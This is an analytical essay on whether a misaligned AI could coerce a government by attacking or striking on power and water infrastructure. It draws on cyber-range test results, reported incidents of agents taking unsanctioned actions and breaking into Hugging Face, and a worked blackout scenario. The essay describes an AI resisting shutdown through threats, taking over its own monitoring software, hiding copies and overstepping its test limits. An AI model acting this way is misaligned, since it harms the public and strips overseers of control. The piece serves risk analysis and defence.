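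## Would infrastructure access give a misaligned AI this power?

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If it could cut off power or water to millions of people, it might be able to bargain with a government even if it had no army and had not defeated the government's. An obvious demand would be that nobody switch it off.

Nobody has publicly reported an AI system trying this. Whether it could work depends on what the system could access, how much harm it could do there, and how a government could respond.

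### Breaking in and going on strike

An AI could hurt people by breaking into infrastructure, as Russian and Chinese hackers have done. It could also stop doing infrastructure work that people had handed over to it, or deliberately do that work badly.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that power and water systems are more fragile than they look. Operators may leave a known software flaw in place for years because they can't interrupt the service to fix it, or because the company that wrote the software has closed. Some electrical transformers take years to replace. In early 2025 only governments and very skilled hackers could mount a sophisticated attack on such systems, but the paper predicted that AI would make this possible for many more people. This part of the paper is mainly about terrorists, but a misaligned AI could exploit the same weaknesses.

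*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave an early version of the other idea, a "strike" by AI systems. The paper explains how developers could argue that a system is safe to release. Under its approach, they examine each part of the system alone and then all the parts together. Developers who looked only at the individual parts could easily miss a strike. If one copy of a model stops scheduling repairs for an electricity company, the company can start another, but if every copy stops, it needs people who remember how to do the job.

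Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a country could come to depend on AI this heavily without anyone deciding to. Companies hand work to AI because their rivals are doing so, and as their staff gradually lose the skills to take it back, switching the AI off becomes harder.

Defenders can end the harm from a break-in by removing the intruder and repairing what it damaged. If an AI instead threatens to strike by withholding its work, switching it off also leaves that work undone, so the government would cause the threatened harm itself.

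An accident unrelated to AI gives some idea of what a strike might look like. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The accident showed how much disruption a trusted supplier can cause without breaking into its customers' systems.

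### Reach: what AI systems had done by December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models by letting them act on their own in simulated networks. In April 2026 it found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the American company Anthropic, could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts in later testing.

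In December AISI announced results from its hardest network so far, Zero Energy, which imitates a well-protected research company. The designers had not planted a way in for the models to find. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An older OpenAI model failed every time.

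A test by the consultancy Booz Allen came closer to real infrastructure by using real industrial controllers in a laboratory version of a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes the results.

| Test | What the models attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | simulated, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts |
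| Cooling Tower | simulated industrial control system | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | simulated, well-defended company network | both Astra models succeeded in every completed run |
| Booz Allen's laboratory | factory testbed with real controllers | models met all eight goals, but paused for human approval before any physical effect |

These tests left out much of what protects a real utility. Zero Energy had automatic security software but no human defenders, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not show a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive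 Capabilities*.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thought the models could probably do more than it had seen. That warning is reasonable, and so is the warning that a defended network may be harder to enter.

Other research found clearer weaknesses. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks published in June, before either Astra model came out, models often missed hidden ways in, failed at long sequences of steps and set off traps laid by the defenders. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the security company Frenos found that leading commercial models could write workable plans for attacking water and power systems about 90 per cent of the time, but did not show that they could choose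 targets or carry out the plans without human direction.

AI agents are models that take actions by themselves, such as running programs. The best evidence that they can get into real systems comes from tests that went wrong. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions by two models during an evaluation, some against real people and organisations. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

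In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack shows that agents can get into a real company's systems, although Hugging Face does not run a power grid.

None of these tests or incidents was an attempt to coerce a government. Other attacks did interrupt essential services in the six months before October 2026, disrupting water utilities in at least seven American states and shutting down a British gas-fired power plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of those attacks to AI.

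An AI could go on strike without breaking into any system, because it would already be inside, just as Algerian bombers were already among the people they attacked. But a strike could affect only the work that people had given the AI. No electricity company is publicly known to need a chatbot-style model to supply power. A strike in 2026 would probably inconvenience office workers and programmers more than it endangered anyone, though that could change as companies give AI more work.

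### Scale: the Texas blackout

In February 2021 a winter storm disabled power stations and gas supplies across Texas. To keep the grid from collapsing, its operator, ERCOT, ordered cuts that left about 4.5 million homes and businesses without electricity, some for days. Many people had no heating in freezing weather.

The state health department eventually counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two thirds of them from exposure to cold. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths in Texas with the number expected at that time of year and estimated that the storm had killed about 700 people, with a plausible range of 426 to 978. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion.

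The storm would have done some of this damage even if the power had stayed on. The official count includes deaths on icy roads, for example, so an AI that caused the same outage in mild weather would probably kill fewer people.

Clymer and colleagues suggest billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples of a catastrophe. The damage in Texas easily passed the first threshold, but the deaths fell short of the second. Kaysen's lowest estimate of American deaths from a few surviving Soviet nuclear weapons was 5 million, about 7,000 times the BuzzFeed estimate for Texas.

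A few days without power is unlikely to make a government give up anything it considers vital. Ukrainians have lived through much longer outages without surrendering.

A longer blackout could be much worse. ERCOT said its grid had come within four minutes and 37 seconds of a total collapse, from which recovery could have taken weeks or longer. Hospitals would eventually run out of fuel for their generators, and water companies would struggle to pump and treat water. No rich country has lost its whole grid for months in modern times, so we don't have good data on how many people would die. An outage twice as long would probably kill more than twice as many people, because people would run out of stored food, fuel and medicine.

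To cause a disaster of that kind, an AI would have to destroy equipment or keep regaining control of it faster than engineers could shut the AI out. None of the tests showed that a model could do this to a national grid.

### Speed: quick to enter, slower to hurt

Russian hackers spent at least six months preparing before they blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015. The typical successful GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. In one laboratory run at Booz Allen, a model got from the edge of the network to the part that controlled machinery in just over 16 minutes.

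This weakens the idea that a shortage of skilled people will keep such attacks small, because an AI that can run many copies of itself doesn't have to train more experts. Thirty attempts at the price of the Zero Energy run would cost about $5,000. Real utilities would be different and perhaps much harder to attack.

Running many attacks at once also makes it easier for defenders to notice one. Suppose an AI tries to enter 30 utilities, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of raising the alarm. If those chances are independent, the probability that nobody notices any of them is

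0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about one in 25. An AI could lower the risk by moving more slowly, but it would then face the same trade-off between speed, intensity and control as the hackers in Ukraine.

Any estimate of these limits is provisional because progress has been so fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends.

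A blackout usually hurts people more slowly than a bomb, however fast the attack. People in New York would have had perhaps half an hour's warning of a Soviet missile. After a power cut, a government has hours or days to open heated shelters, move patients and send out fuel. Some people would still die, especially those who rely on electrical medical equipment, but much of the harm would depend on how well the government used that time.

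### Survival: the AI and its access

An AI that threatens a power grid has to keep itself running and keep its access to the grid. If the utility shuts it out, a copy hidden on another continent can survive, but it has to find another way in. Volt Typhoon can lose its access in the same way.

In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, pointed out that a powerful AI could be hard to hide because running it may take much more hardware than storing a copy. If a model took up 80 terabytes and each chip could hold 80 gigabytes, it would need 1,000 chips to fit into memory, and large groups of such chips are fairly easy to identify. He thought an AI might get around this by making smaller versions of itself, though they would not be able to do everything the original could.

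Shulman concluded that a hostile AI would be most vulnerable early on, and so might hide until it was stronger. This early vulnerability is a serious problem for an AI that wants to make threats, because a threat reveals its presence.

A government could cut off the electricity to a suspect data centre or ask its owner to shut it down. These steps would work best if the AI were running in a few known places. They would be harder to take if copies were running in many countries, especially if some of their governments refused to help or didn't believe the warning.

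*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines three options for the United States if an AI had already spread around the world. Each might have global effects, and the United States might be able to carry it out alone.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings might shield many computers, including those in data centres. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

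Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it can't be done from a single point. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where companies connect their networks, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. The United States could try to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run the directory's central servers are based there. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

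Vermeer's other option is to release programs that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. He considers this more promising but highly speculative, and thinks people could lose control of those programs too. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, so preventing the situation matters most.

Vermeer's findings are not evidence that an AI attacking a grid today would be impossible to stop. He left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he noted would probably be better when the targets are known. His scenario also assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, but an AI in 2026 needed people to run power stations, replace broken chips and repair cooling systems.

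The AI's own need for electricity also limits what it can threaten. It could black out one region while running in another, or rely for a while on a data centre's backup generators. But a long national blackout would probably shut down many of its own computers, along with the factories and repair crews that supported them.

Shulman suggested that this might not deter a misaligned AI. Developers constantly start and stop copies of AI models during training, so an AI might not care whether any particular copy survived. It could accept heavy losses as long as a few copies remained and could rebuild what they needed. Shulman acknowledged that rebuilding modern industry from a small base would take technology far beyond what exists now.

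An AI that threatened to stop working would not need a hidden copy to survive in quite the same way. If a country depended on the AI, shutting it down would cause the harm it had threatened. The country's best protection would be a replacement that did not share the AI's aims, such as an older system, a different company's model or trained staff. Another copy of the same model might also refuse to work.

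### Control: who could promise to stop?

An AI that had switched off a grid could stop interfering with it but might not be able to restore power. Engineers would have to check the equipment, repair any damage and restart power stations in the right order. In the CrowdStrike accident, the company withdrew its update in under an hour and a half, but technicians spent days repairing computers, many by hand.

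An AI that had only stopped working would have better control, because it could start again. But its victims might not want it to, because they would have to trust it with the same systems, knowing that it could stop again whenever it wanted something else.

A government would also need to know whom it was dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a 2025 exercise in which participants advised an imaginary US president during a worldwide cyberattack. They learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and RAND gave the agents no known motives. Identifying the attacker emerged as a major need. Agents that make no demands can't coerce anyone, even if they do great harm.

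If an AI made a demand, a human criminal could claim to be the AI, or the AI could claim to be a human criminal. The AI could prove its identity by predicting the next outage, but doing so would help engineers find it.

A misaligned AI might also be unable to speak for all of its copies. If each copy acts by itself, one could promise to stop while others carried on. An AI that tightly controlled its copies could make a more believable promise.

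This doubt reduces what a victim should be willing to concede. The earlier rule for nuclear threats was to give in only if the expected harm of refusing exceeds the cost of the concession, or pH > V. That assumes that giving in removes the danger. If there is still a probability q that the harm comes anyway, the condition becomes

(p − q)H > V

If refusing and complying are equally dangerous, even a tiny concession is pointless because it doesn't reduce the danger. An AI would therefore gain from being predictable and keeping small promises, which is difficult if nobody knows what it wants.

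### Threatening before it can win

Shulman made the strongest case that a misaligned AI could use threats before it was strong enough to win by force. In his scenario, the AI first takes control of the computers it runs on, including the software people use to monitor it. People could still physically destroy those computers, so the AI develops a disease that could kill most of humanity and threatens to release it if anyone attacks its servers.

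Shulman thought such a disease would need much less equipment than a nuclear arsenal, because most of the difficulty lay in the science. A government would then be dealing with something more like a nuclear power than a criminal. He said this would not be enough to take over everything, but it could hold off countermeasures while the AI built robots and factories it controlled. The AI could also offer new technology to governments that helped it, and warn each one that a rival might accept if it refused.

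Patel objected that a government might prefer terrible losses to handing power to an AI that was trying to take over. Shulman replied that people facing certain death might accept a promise of good treatment, even if they could not tell whether the AI would keep it.

That reply works much better for a disease that could kill almost everyone than for a blackout. A government facing several hundred or even several thousand deaths can refuse and expect most of its people to survive. Infrastructure access might help an AI steal money, spread, or disrupt the response to another attack, but it does not by itself provide the threat that Shulman's argument depends on.

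The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capabilities from the power people give it. In their view, organisations can limit a system's access, monitor it and keep ways of shutting it off, and they tend to adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that society should be resilient enough to absorb an attack and recover, whoever or whatever caused it. They point out that cybersecurity defenders can use automated tools to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

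The attack on Hugging Face counts against some of this optimism, because agents taking a test reached another company's systems. Finding a flaw quickly also doesn't help defenders if a water company then takes years to fix it, and Hendrycks and colleagues are right that this favours attackers.

The argument for resilience has held up better than the argument for containment. A utility that can disconnect its control systems and run its equipment by hand is safer from an AI, a foreign government and its own mistakes, and it can act before working out which of them is responsible. Utilities remain vulnerable where equipment can't be replaced quickly and where staff no longer know how to work without automation.

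### A regional blackout, worked through

Suppose in a cold January a misaligned AI has gained control of switching systems in a region with 2 million electricity customers. It tells the government to leave its data centres running or the region will lose power. To prove it isn't bluffing, it cuts off one town for an hour.

Scaling the Texas figures down by number of customers suggests that a similar outage across the whole region would kill roughly 110 to 310 people and cost $36 billion to $58 billion. Officials think the AI is 90 per cent likely to attack if they refuse and 40 per cent likely to attack eventually even if they comply. Giving in would therefore lower the chance of an attack by 50 percentage points and avoid, on average, about 55 to 155 deaths and $18 billion to $29 billion in losses.

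If the AI wanted only money, it might get some. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, paid hackers about $4.4 million after their attack led it to stop deliveries. The payment was far smaller than the losses a long shutdown would have caused. Governments may be more reluctant to pay than companies, because paying could encourage other attackers, but a small enough demand could succeed.

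This AI demands that the government let it keep running. If officials agree, it can look for more utilities to attack and return with a larger demand. The concession could eventually do far more harm than the blackout, so officials refuse. They also have a reason to keep talking, because utilities across the region now know from the demonstration that they have an intruder.

By evening, staff have disconnected the remote controls at sites serving half of the customers and are running those sites by hand. The AI sees that it is losing access and cuts off power to the other million customers. The equipment is intact, so engineers restore most of the power within three days. At the Texas rate, between 55 and 155 people die, perhaps fewer if the shelters open in time. The government then shuts down the data centres, so the threat has failed even though the AI carried it out.

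The outcome could be different if the AI had destroyed equipment. Suppose 750,000 customers will be without power for months because there are not enough spare transformers, and the government has to move well over a million people in midwinter. The AI says it can do the same in three other regions, and officials can't rule that out. This time it asks them to wait only a week before acting against its data centres.

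They might agree, because a week's delay is a much smaller concession than an open-ended promise to leave the AI alone, and utilities in the other regions could use the time to disconnect their controls. But the AI could also use the week to spread more copies or prepare a worse threat. If it can do neither before the utilities finish, the government can shut down the data centres at the end of the week with much less to fear.
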